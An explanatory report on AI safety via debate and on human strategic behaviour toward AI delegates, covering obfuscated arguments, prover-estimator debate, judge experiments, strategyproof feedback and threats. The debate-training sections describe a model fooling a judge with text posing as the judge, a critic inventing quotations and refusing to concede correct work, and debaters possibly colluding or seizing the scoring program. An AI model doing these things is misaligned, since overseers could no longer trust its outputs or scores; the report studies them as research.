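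The two systems, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then the human judge, Hugh, decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises Alice's chance of winning lowers Bob's by the same amount. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Hugh's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. Each needs only the most damaging reply, so neither lists everything there is to say about the two places. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has admitted that Bob had a good answer to Alaska.

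The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a liar should usually lose to an equally capable opponent. Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium, both systems would then tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

### One path through the tree

In HCH, a copy of Hugh answers each sub-question. If each question splits into b parts and the splitting repeats for n levels, there are bⁿ questions at the bottom of the tree. A debate follows one branch at each level, so it visits only about n questions. In the earlier tree of 1.1 billion people, where everyone asked ten questions, a debate would pass through ten people.

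Counting prime numbers shows why one path can be enough. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims seven. She has to say how many there are in each half of the range. Hugh can check that her two figures add up to seven, so at least one must be too high. She says four from 0 to 7, which is right, and three from 8 to 15, which is one too many. Bob picks the second half. Each time Alice divides the range again, she has to put the extra prime somewhere, and Bob follows it to 12 to 15, then to 14 and 15, and finally to 15. Hugh sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses.

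Bob made four choices and Hugh checked one number instead of sixteen. With about a million numbers, Bob would need twenty choices. Hugh can trust the result for the whole tree because Bob had a strong incentive to choose branches where Alice was lying.

Debate also needs fewer levels than amplification for some questions. To find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations by comparing them in pairs, an amplification tree needs about ten levels. In a debate, Alice names a place and Bob wins if he can name a better one.

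### What the complexity result assumes

To measure the power of debate, Irving and colleagues replaced Hugh with a program, H, that can solve the problems in P, as Hubinger later did for HCH. If one AI system supplies an answer for H to check, it can solve those in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Adding an opponent gives Alice a harder test, which she passes if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

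Here q is the question, x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's reply, and 1 is a verdict for Alice. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class that Hubinger first proved weak HCH could reach.

The result also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. It shows that a weak judge does not necessarily limit what debate can achieve.

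"AI Safety via Debate" also reports one small experiment, in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When two players who could see the whole digit argued for different labels and took turns revealing pixels, the judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time. The players could not lie about a pixel, and the dishonest player had to choose its false label in advance. When the dishonest player did not have to commit to a label, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent. The players chose their pixels by searching through possible moves, so the experiment did not show whether training would produce good debaters.

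### A flaw that nobody can find

Bob beat Alice over the primes because he knew which of her figures was false. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates between people on physics questions, in which the honest side often had no such knowledge. The dishonest side could build an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a few false steps that neither debater can locate, even though both know the conclusion is wrong.

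Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody knows its prime factors, although a quick test proves that it has some. Alice claims that it has none. She splits this into the claims that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these is false, but he can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. So he guesses, and after the next split he has to guess again.

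Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, one of them false, and every split divides it in half. If Bob knows where the false step is, he reaches it in ten choices. If he guesses, his chance is one in 1,024, so Hugh almost always examines a true step and Alice wins. Hugh can't simply distrust long arguments, because a sound one looks much the same to him. Every step he checks is correct, and the other debater insists there must be a mistake somewhere.

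Hugh might learn to recognise the trick with RSA-2048, but the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. Barnes and Christiano believe they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. She argues that the subclaim supports her answer, then defends that subclaim in the same way with another. If her answer is wrong, she soon has several false claims to reason from, but she doesn't know which of her claims are false.

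The researchers had stopped simpler tricks, such as saying something vague and later claiming whichever meaning suited the debater. Their remedy, cross-examination, saves a copy of the debater when she makes a statement. Her opponent can later question the copy, which has no record of the rest of the debate and so can't tailor its answers to it. They found no similar remedy for obfuscated arguments.

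The complexity result doesn't show this problem because it assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and could factor any number. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if Bob's power is limited, Hugh can trust only arguments that are small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They expect the same limit to affect amplification. This could exclude a good deal of expert knowledge, such as a doctor's well-founded confidence in a diagnosis that she can't justify step by step to a layperson.

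*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a version of debate in which the honest side can win with limited computation, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. That may be impossible because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an argument a person could follow can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own route to the answer is short.

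### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes Alice the prover, who splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob the estimator, who estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains in proportion to his error, and he loses the same amount. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach something Hugh can judge.

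Say Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is 90 per cent likely to be true. Alice picks one and says that 90 per cent is too low. If Hugh could judge it immediately, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 once in ten, so on average she would gain

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Obfuscation therefore earns her nothing. If all ten were true and she knew it, she would gain 0.1 every time.

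Bob could also use small doubts to attack a sound argument. If Alice's conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, he can doubt each one slightly, and these doubts add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires an argument whose conclusion is not too sensitive to small errors in its subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

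Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two-thirds of the published studies. A critic would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove that majority, so the argument has a ρ of 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10. When ρ is as large as the number of subclaims, as in a proof where every step must hold, the theorem offers no reduction in work compared with checking the entire argument.

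Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim in her own argument correctly, and Hugh must be right about the ones that reach him. Each claim must split into only a few parts, because the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q parts, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

Under these conditions an honest Alice can come out ahead against any Bob. Even if her argument is unstable, Bob can keep her average score down to roughly what her correct answers earn, without using much more computation than she does. So the scheme rejects some true but delicate arguments to avoid accepting false ones. But an honest Alice's guaranteed gain is only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ in a debate with d levels. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, that is 1/4,096, and with a judge as inconsistent as a person, she might need a huge number of debates to learn that honesty improves her score.

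The first published version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of the researchers found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new proof.

### Does debate make judges more accurate?

Most experiments have tested something simpler than these schemes. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, for example, describes a judge who reads the whole exchange as one conversation instead of descending a tree.

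In 2022, short debates about a story failed to make people more accurate. Later experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge could see only through their quotations. Judges then did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that researchers had assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy easy to beat. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained the debaters. Michael reported in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that debate was the only method they tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. Some of the benefit in these experiments probably came from quoting the hidden text, since debate helped less when the judge could read it too.

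The largest recent test with human judges had no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five experiments and asked them about little-known developments in science and technology. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and chose again. Language models also served as judges.

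| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The human judges' improvement is encouraging but modest. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the debate group started below that, partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to hold a false belief about the topic. The group with a single adviser started ten points higher, so it had fewer errors to correct. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance, but most of the model judges did not improve nearly as much as the people did.

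*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. In its version, one model solves a coding or logic problem, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker model then judges the solution. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by getting the judge to stop accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken. Extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

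### Training against a judge who can be fooled

Debate is meant for training systems, so the more important test is whether the judge remains reliable while the debaters learn to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker, fixed model as judge. They compared training with and without a critic. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress.

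Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Well before the end of training, nearly all its solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or the critic, and its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. This difference between training with and without a critic is small, but the model trained with a critic also stayed near its peak. That matters because a developer who can't measure accuracy won't know when to stop training.

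This worked only because the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented that, but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces players that fool the judge unless something restrains them. They also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

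### Will the debaters stay honest, and stay opponents?

Even if honesty wins at equilibrium, training may not reach that equilibrium. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both systems become honest and lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, so that the first to start lying again wins. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by pitting systems from different stages of training against each other, and saw no clear sign of them.

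But the players can settle on stable strategies that aren't honest. The critic in that experiment scored only when the solver lost, and by late in training it rarely admitted that a solution was correct, even when instructed to do so. It invented quotations when the judge was weaker. In the 2018 game Bob could agree with Alice, so this is partly a result of the changed rules. A further test is more worrying, because a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict improved only slowly, even though the same model could be trained to recognise correct solutions. Debate needs a model that can both recognise the truth and convince the judge of it, and the second was harder.

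Debate also requires the two systems not to cooperate against Hugh. Zero-sum scoring discourages this, because Bob gives up a chance to win whenever he lets the other system's lie pass. Nobody can define honesty precisely enough in advance to give both systems a bonus whenever both are honest, and the two could earn such a bonus by telling lies that agree.

The scoring deters cooperation only as long as the systems are trying to win. If they are copies of one model that has picked up some other goal, both might keep quiet about a flaw that serves that goal, and Hugh would see what looked like an ordinary debate. A system that gained control of the scoring program could also record a win for both. In the closest thing to a test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. Training largely overrode the solver's instructions,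 and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level, although the judge did worse. The researchers call this a mild test, and they left goals that a model has learned, rather than been given in a prompt, for future work.

Hugh's own mistakes matter most if they are systematic, because a debater can learn to exploit them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. If both debaters learn the same tricks, the effects may cancel out, but a prejudice about the answer would still favour one side. For example, if Hugh badly wants to believe that his savings are safe, only the debater who tells him so benefits.

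The weighted vote in Carro and colleagues' experiment suggests that juries may help. But when panels of similar judges discussed the case, judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In diverse panels, they switched more often when they were wrong. A jury of copies of Hugh would be about as uniform as a panel can be.

### Human feedback with extra steps?

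Some sceptics see debate as ordinary training on human ratings, with extra steps that make it harder to tell whether the training works. They argue that ratings teach a model to produce answers people like without making it care what people want, and that a more elaborate way of producing the ratings won't change that. They also point out that people can't settle many of the debates they already have.

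Supporters can accept that debate is a form of human feedback and still argue that adding an opponent makes a difference. The judge hears from someone who gains by exposing mistakes, so some answers that would have fooled her no longer score well. Kenton and colleagues' comparison of results with and without a critic supports this. The scheme assumes that the judge wants to find the truth and that telling the truth is the best way to persuade her, but the debaters need not care about the truth themselves. For a system that acts in the world, the debate can take place after the action, as an audit.

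This is a good reply to the complaint about extra steps, but it only addresses the quality of the ratings. A model could still earn good ratings in training and behave differently afterwards, and Irving and colleagues expect developers to need other methods alongside debate. The sceptics also doubt that any experiment on present systems could show that debate will work with far more capable ones. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and debaters were similar models, whereas a person judging a superhuman system would be much less capable than the debaters. They think the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks without checkable answers, where persuasive nonsense may be much harder to tell from sound reasoning.

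## How do people behave in strategic dealings with AI systems?

Someone who bargains has to guess what the other side will do while the other side is guessing about them, whereas the judge of a debate only has to work out which side is right. Clifton's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk claims that when humans are in the loop, their responses will determine how opportunities for cooperation and conflict turn out. Those humans include an AI system's opponents, the principal who instructs it, and the people whose answers or ratings trained it.

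### Turning down a bad offer

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide 10 units and a responder accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about her own payoff accepts 1, because 1 is more than nothing, and a proposer who expects this offers 1 and keeps 9. But in experiments, proposals cluster around an equal split, and many responders refuse low offers. Experimenters have found this in several countries and with larger sums of money.

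Suppose Hugh refuses any offer below 3, and a company trains a delegate to imitate him. A proposer who knows this will offer the delegate 3 instead of 1, so Hugh gains from his willingness to turn down money. But if the proposer doesn't know and offers 1, the delegate refuses and both sides get nothing.

Suppose a share q of proposers know Hugh's rule and offer 3, while the rest offer 1. Hugh's delegate earns 3q on average. A delegate known to accept anything would earn 1 every time, so Hugh's rule earns more if q is above one-third. If half the proposers know the rule, his delegate averages 1.5, but the proposers' average falls from 9 to 3.5, so the two sides together get 5 units instead of 10.

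Two stubborn delegates can fail to reach a deal that their principals might have made. If each principal thinks he deserves 6 of the 10 units and has trained his delegate to insist on it, no division will satisfy both delegates, and both principals get nothing. Either principal might have settled for 5 after thinking it over.

It is also unclear which rule the delegate would learn. If all of Hugh's recorded answers concern divisions of 10 units, they fit "refuse less than 3 units" and "refuse less than 30 per cent" equally well. With a million units to divide, a delegate using the first rule would accept 3, while one using the second would refuse 299,999.

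Decomposition could change the rule again. A copy of Hugh who reads that the other side has offered 2 units out of 10 may feel insulted and refuse, but a copy who is asked only whether 2 is better than 0 will say yes. Depending on how the group splits the question, amplification could remove Hugh's sense of fairness, and with it the reason he gets better offers, without anyone deciding that it should.

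A language model may also follow a human habit more rigidly than a human would. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had language models play rock-paper-scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The models used human rules of thumb, such as switching strategy depending on how the last round went, but applied them more rigidly than people do and responded less to changes in the game. Hugh might accept 2 units in the ultimatum game from someone who plainly can't afford 3, while a model that behaved as rigidly there would refuse.

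### What people expect from a machine

The "beauty contest" is a number-guessing game that measures how far ahead people think. In the three-player version, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If a player expects the other two to pick 50 on average, the number x that hits the target exactly is given by

x = 2/3 × (50 + 50 + x)/3,

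which is about 29. If she expects the others to work this out and pick 29, she should pick 16, and one more step takes her to 9. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

People usually stop after a few steps of reasoning and choose numbers well above zero. They tend to assume that others think less far ahead than they do. Clifton asks in the agenda whether people would still assume this about a computer they believed to be highly intelligent.

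Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested this with 72 students in April 2024. The students played for a £3 prize, first against two other students and later against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. They learned no results until the end. Their average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Half the students chose a lower number against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38 per cent chose a higher number, by about 7 points. Three students chose zero against people, and eleven chose it against the models.

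Six of those eleven explained that the models would be able to reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would pick the same number and share the prize. That expectation is strange, because the prize is £3 however many people share it.

The evidence that students chose lower numbers is weaker than the averages suggest. Every student played against people first, so some may have chosen lower numbers later because they understood the game better. One of the four sessions began with the human version of this game, which left the most room for learning. Without that session, the gap between the averages shrinks to about 4 points and could easily be due to chance. The increase in zeros holds up somewhat better, from 5.6 to 16.7 per cent, but is also borderline. Barak and Costa-Gomes think that the strongest strategic reasoners account for much of the change,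 but that group is tiny, and the paper gives its size as 12 in one place and 17 in another.

Some students expected the models to pick zero, but both picked 50. ChatGPT justified its choice by naming a different game. The mistake did not hurt these students' results, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both pick 50.

The same mistake could be expensive in the ultimatum game. A proposer who thinks of Hugh's delegate as a calculating machine will offer it 1, and a delegate trained on Hugh will refuse. The more people believe that machines are rational, the smaller q becomes, and Hugh's rule stops being profitable once q falls below one-third. He could tell everyone about the rule, but people might not believe him, because every principal has a reason to claim a tougher rule than the one they actually use.

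Expecting AI systems to cooperate creates a different risk. Someone who believes they tend to share may make a generous first offer to an AI delegate whose principal told it to take as much as it can.

These expectations will probably change quickly. Both models are now several generations old, and people who use newer ones every day may expect them to play quite differently.

### A demand that can go up later

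A laboratory war game shows how much people's behaviour depends on whether the other side can make binding commitments. In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015), 70 students at Harvard played the leaders of two countries bargaining over a prize worth 10 points. Country A demands a share, and Country B either accepts or goes to war, which takes 2 points from each side. In the first stage the countries are equally strong, so war leaves each with 5 − 2 = 3 points. If B accepts, the game moves to a second stage in which A is stronger, and war gives A 7 − 2 = 5 points and B 3 − 2 = 1.

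Suppose A demands 6 points in the first stage. If the computer holds A to that demand, B gets 4 points by accepting or 3 by fighting, so B should accept. If A can raise its demand later, it can ask for 9 in the second stage, when B would get only 1 point from a war. If B foresees this, it fights immediately and both sides get 3 points. A would have got 6 if it had been held to its first demand, so it would be glad to bind itself to that demand if it could.

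If both sides know the costs of war, the theory predicts that they will never fight when A's demand is binding and always fight when it isn't. The share of games that ended in war was as follows:

| | A's first demand is binding | A can raise its demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides know both costs of war | 17% | 63% |
| Each side knows only its own cost | 23% | 55% |

The students switched conditions after five rounds. Wars became more common among those who lost the binding demand and less common among those who gained it, which makes it unlikely that one group was simply more warlike. Hiding the other side's cost of war made no significant difference.

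People departed from the theory in both directions. Some went to war even when A's demand was binding, possibly for the same reason that people refuse low offers in the ultimatum game. If A demands 7 points, B gets 3 whether it accepts or fights, so it can punish A's greed without losing points. When A could raise its demand, more than a third of games still ended peacefully. B may have trusted A, or may not have thought ahead.

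Later work on a similar game supports the main result. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) found fewer wars when the rising side could commit itself, when the shift in power was smaller, and when players could communicate or dealt with each other repeatedly. By contrast, *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) found that bargaining broke down more often when players were more likely to meet again. These findings may be compatible, because a longer future gives players time to build trust but also gives a side that has become stronger more time to exploit its advantage.

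AI delegates might make binding promises easier if the other side can inspect how a delegate works and confirm that it will keep its word. But a principal who can overrule the delegate later is in the same position as Country A when it can raise its demand. The power to change decisions is a large part of the reason for keeping a human in the loop, and it makes the delegate's promises harder to rely on.

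### Do people instruct machines to act as they would?

Training a delegate on Hugh's answers works as intended only if those answers reflect how he would behave himself, and research on dishonesty suggests that they may not. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants privately rolled a digital die and reported the result, with more money for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported their own rolls, but the share fell as low as 12 to 16 per cent when they left the reporting to a machine.

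How much cheating people asked for depended on how they instructed the machine. Some wrote explicit rules, some chose examples for it to learn from, some set a goal between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, and some wrote instructions in ordinary language. An earlier version of the work, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that people asked for more cheating when they could choose examples or set a broad goal, because they could then get it without telling the machine what to do. This happened whether delegating was optional or required.

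This is a problem for imitation, because choosing examples is one way of training a delegate. Hugh might report his own die roll honestly but choose examples of inflated reports for a machine to learn from. A machine that copied those examples accurately would behave less honestly than he does. A delegate's honesty could therefore depend on whether its developers asked Hugh "What did you roll?" or "What should the machine report?"

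HCH also relies on repeated delegation. If the Hugh at the top asks for the best possible terms in a negotiation, a copy three levels down may have to decide whether to invent a rival offer. The Hugh at the top didn't ask for a lie, and the copy may feel that he is only following instructions. In the ideal tree, the copy is a person and might refuse. In the experiments, Köbis and colleagues found that machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. Distillation could therefore remove the willingness to refuse that the scheme had relied on, unless the training questions included enough cases in which Hugh said no.

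These die-roll results are only indirect evidence about bargaining, where the other side can walk away or retaliate. Someone who would exaggerate a die roll through a machine may be more careful when facing those risks. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, list as an open question whether delegation to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest.

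Research suggests that a few machines could change how a whole group behaves. In one experiment, a small number of bots that acted partly at random helped people coordinate. In some mathematical models, a small share of agents that always cooperate can sustain cooperation among the rest. But such models usually assume that the artificial agents act independently. If thousands of principals use delegates built on the same AI model, one update could make all the delegates tougher or softer at the same time.

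### Raters who want to steer the system

Copies of Hugh share his aims, so they have no reason to mislead one another. But companies that train AI systems collect ratings from many people, who may want different things from the resulting system and so may have a reason to lie.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters. Suppose the raters, Nadia and Owen, are training a delegate to buy supplies for a company. Nadia cares only about price, and Owen only about staying on good terms with the suppliers. The delegate can bargain politely or aggressively, and the developer chooses whichever style has the higher total score.

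| | Polite | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Nadia (price) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Value to Owen (good terms) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| Total if Nadia lies | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both are honest, the developer chooses the polite style and Nadia gets 1/2. But she can pretend to dislike good terms as much as she likes low prices. The polite style then appears to be worth 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 to her, its total drops to 1/2, and the developer chooses the aggressive style. Nadia gets 3/4 and Owen gets nothing. In practice, she would pretend by choosing the ruder reply whenever the developer asked her to compare two.

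The damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one rater among many gains a tiny amount by claiming to care strongly about something nobody values. The system switches to a policy that provides plenty of it, and the other raters lose almost everything.

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by lying, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, the worst-case result of any strategyproof method is at most 1/k as good for the group as the best available policy.

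The proof treats the choice of a policy as an election in which the raters vote. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory implies that if an election has at least three possible winners and no voter can ever gain by lying, the same voter must always decide the outcome. Suppose there are five raters, and the deciding rater's favourite policy is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the other four, while another policy is worth nearly 1 to all five. The method picks her favourite, so the group gets about 1 when it could have had nearly 5. Choosing at random among methods of this kind doesn't improve the worst case.

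Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by adding assumptions and using medians. Their method estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature of the system's behaviour, then takes the median weight for each feature. Say five raters give politeness weights of −1, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The average is 0.8 and the median is 1, so the system should be polite either way. If the first rater claims a weight of −100, the average falls to −19, which would make the system rude, but the median is still 1, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

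The method has to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons, so a lie can still help a little. The most a rater can gain is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. Four times as many comparisons would halve that limit. The method also chooses somewhat worse policies than one that knew everyone's true weights. The guaranteed limit on this loss is roughly proportional to

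√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

Adding raters shrinks the first part but increases the second. If the number of raters doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

The assumptions are demanding, however, because the designer must be able to adjust each feature without affecting the others. In Nadia and Owen's case, the designer would have to be able to choose a bargaining style worth 3/4 on price and 1/2 on good terms. Both would be happy with it, and Nadia would have no reason to lie. Real negotiations are difficult because such a style often doesn't exist.

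The median also has to be close to the average once there are many raters. This is a reasonable assumption if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority feels much more strongly than everyone else. If two raters in five give aggressive bargaining a weight of −10 and the other three give it 1, the median is 1 but the average is −3.4. Adding more raters in the same proportions doesn't close the gap. The minority could be the people who would suffer most from a failed negotiation.

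A developer could instead choose raters who have nothing to gain, or look for raters whose answers shift suspiciously towards one outcome. These measures may be enough for a shopping assistant, but disinterested raters are harder to find for a delegate that will negotiate between two countries or between a company and its workers.

### From a few pounds to a war

The stakes in these experiments were small. Barak and Costa-Gomes offered £3 for each win, and Quek paid 50 cents a point. According to Clifton's agenda, the size of the stakes affects some kinds of behaviour more than others, so whether a result would hold at higher stakes has to be judged case by case.

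People probably refuse low offers less often when the offers are large in absolute terms. Hugh may find it much harder to turn down a tenth of the price of a house than a tenth of the price of a lunch. But leaders who bargain over territory may care more about humiliation than students do, and may have supporters who would punish them for giving in.

Fear of a broken promise could have a larger effect when more is at stake. In the supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek notes that a betrayed student in the experiment loses a few dollars, whereas a betrayed country may lose lives. If people are less trusting when they have more to lose, the experiment understates the danger. Quek also looked at Japan's decisions before the Pacific War. An American oil embargo threatened to weaken Japan steadily, and its leaders soon moved towards war. This fits the laboratory result, but it is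 a single case, and the war had many other causes.

There is less evidence on delegation. People who let a machine exaggerate a die roll risked very little, whereas a false tax return can lead to a fine. Larger rewards would also make cheating more tempting, and it is hard to say whether the greater risk or the larger reward would have the stronger effect.

For a system trained on human answers, though, low-stakes decisions may matter even if people behave quite differently when the stakes are high. A developer who wants to know how Hugh would respond to a military ultimatum can't put him in a real war, so they will have to ask him about an imaginary one, probably when he has nothing to lose. If he refuses a bad offer because he loses nothing by refusing, the delegate may learn to refuse even when the losses would be large.

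## How do threats work against someone who is represented by an AI?

Suppose Hugh owns a shipping company and a delegate runs it for him, answering every question as Hugh would if he could consult many copies of himself. One night a competitor, Marta, messages the delegate and threatens to wreck Hugh's cranes unless it signs over a harbour contract. The delegate replies before Hugh wakes up.

Clifton's agenda uses HCH as one model of a powerful delegate, and it describes threats between delegates, or between people with AI help, as an especially worrying way for cooperation to fail. Marta's threat works much like the one from the man in the lane who shouted that he would ram the other car. The woman in that car could decide on the spot, but training may have settled the delegate's response months earlier. If Marta can buy the same system, she can also test her own copy to see how often it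 gives in.

### One threat in numbers

Suppose the contract is worth £40 million. If the delegate gives in, Hugh loses £40 million and Marta gains £40 million. Wrecking the cranes would cost Hugh £100 million and Marta £10 million. If Marta makes no threat, neither gains or loses anything. Suppose also that she has bound herself to wreck the cranes if the delegate refuses, perhaps by giving the job to a program she can't stop.

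Let p be the probability that the delegate gives in. Marta can expect

40p − 10(1 − p) = 50p − 10,

so the threat pays when p is above 0.2. Hugh can expect

−40p − 100(1 − p) = 60p − 100.

If the delegate refuses three times out of four, Marta still makes 2.5 on average, while Hugh loses 85.

Before any threat, Hugh wants p to be below 0.2 so that Marta leaves him alone. Once she has committed to a threat, he wants p to be as high as possible, because losing 40 is better than losing 100. A delegate that makes a new decision each time will give in, and anyone who knows this will threaten it.

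Reputation can change both sides' payoffs. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, carrying out a threat can earn fear or respect and make later threats more credible, although the signal it sends probably hurts the threatener more often than it helps. If Marta expects wrecked cranes to bring her 15 in concessions from other companies, carrying out the threat leaves her 5 better off, so she gains from threatening even if the delegate always refuses.

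Giving in also encourages others to make threats. If each surrender brings another demand of the same size with probability f, a delegate that always gives in loses 40/(1 − f) on average, which reaches 100 when f is 0.6. Above that, the delegate would lose less by refusing once, provided the refusal ended the demands.

### Refusing every time

Hugh could tell his delegate never to give in to threats. If Marta knows this, she expects to lose 10 by threatening him, so she doesn't, and Hugh loses nothing by the policy.

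But suppose Marta has dealt with similar companies and believes that their delegates give in half the time. She expects to make 15, so she commits herself. Hugh's delegate refuses, so he loses 100 and she loses 10. Both would have done better if the delegate had given in, and the policy didn't deter Marta because she learned of it too late.

Let r be the probability that Marta commits herself without finding out what Hugh's delegate would do. If the delegate never gives in, Hugh loses 100r on average. If it always gives in and everyone knows this, he faces a threat every time and loses 40. So refusing is the better of these two policies when r is below 0.4.

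The delegate must also be able to tell which demands are threats. A bank that will repossess Hugh's ships unless he keeps up his payments isn't making a threat in this report's sense, because repossession is in the bank's interest once he stops paying. Refusing to pay gives the bank no reason to back off, so a delegate that had learned to refuse anything phrased as "pay, or else" would lose the ships.

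### Giving in some of the time

Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends giving in with a probability just low enough that the threatener doesn't gain from making the threat. The idea comes from a story by Yudkowsky in which children play the ultimatum game. If a responder thinks that 5 out of 10 is fair and the proposer offers her 4, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer keeps 6 if she accepts, so on average he gets slightly less than the 5 he would have got from a fair offer. She still gets 4 most of the time.

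Samin applies this to a game of Chicken in which a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other swerves and −100 if they crash, while a fair arrangement would give each driver 2. The other driver can swerve about 97 per cent of the time and still make the refusal unprofitable, since

5 × 0.97 − 100 × 0.03 = 1.85.

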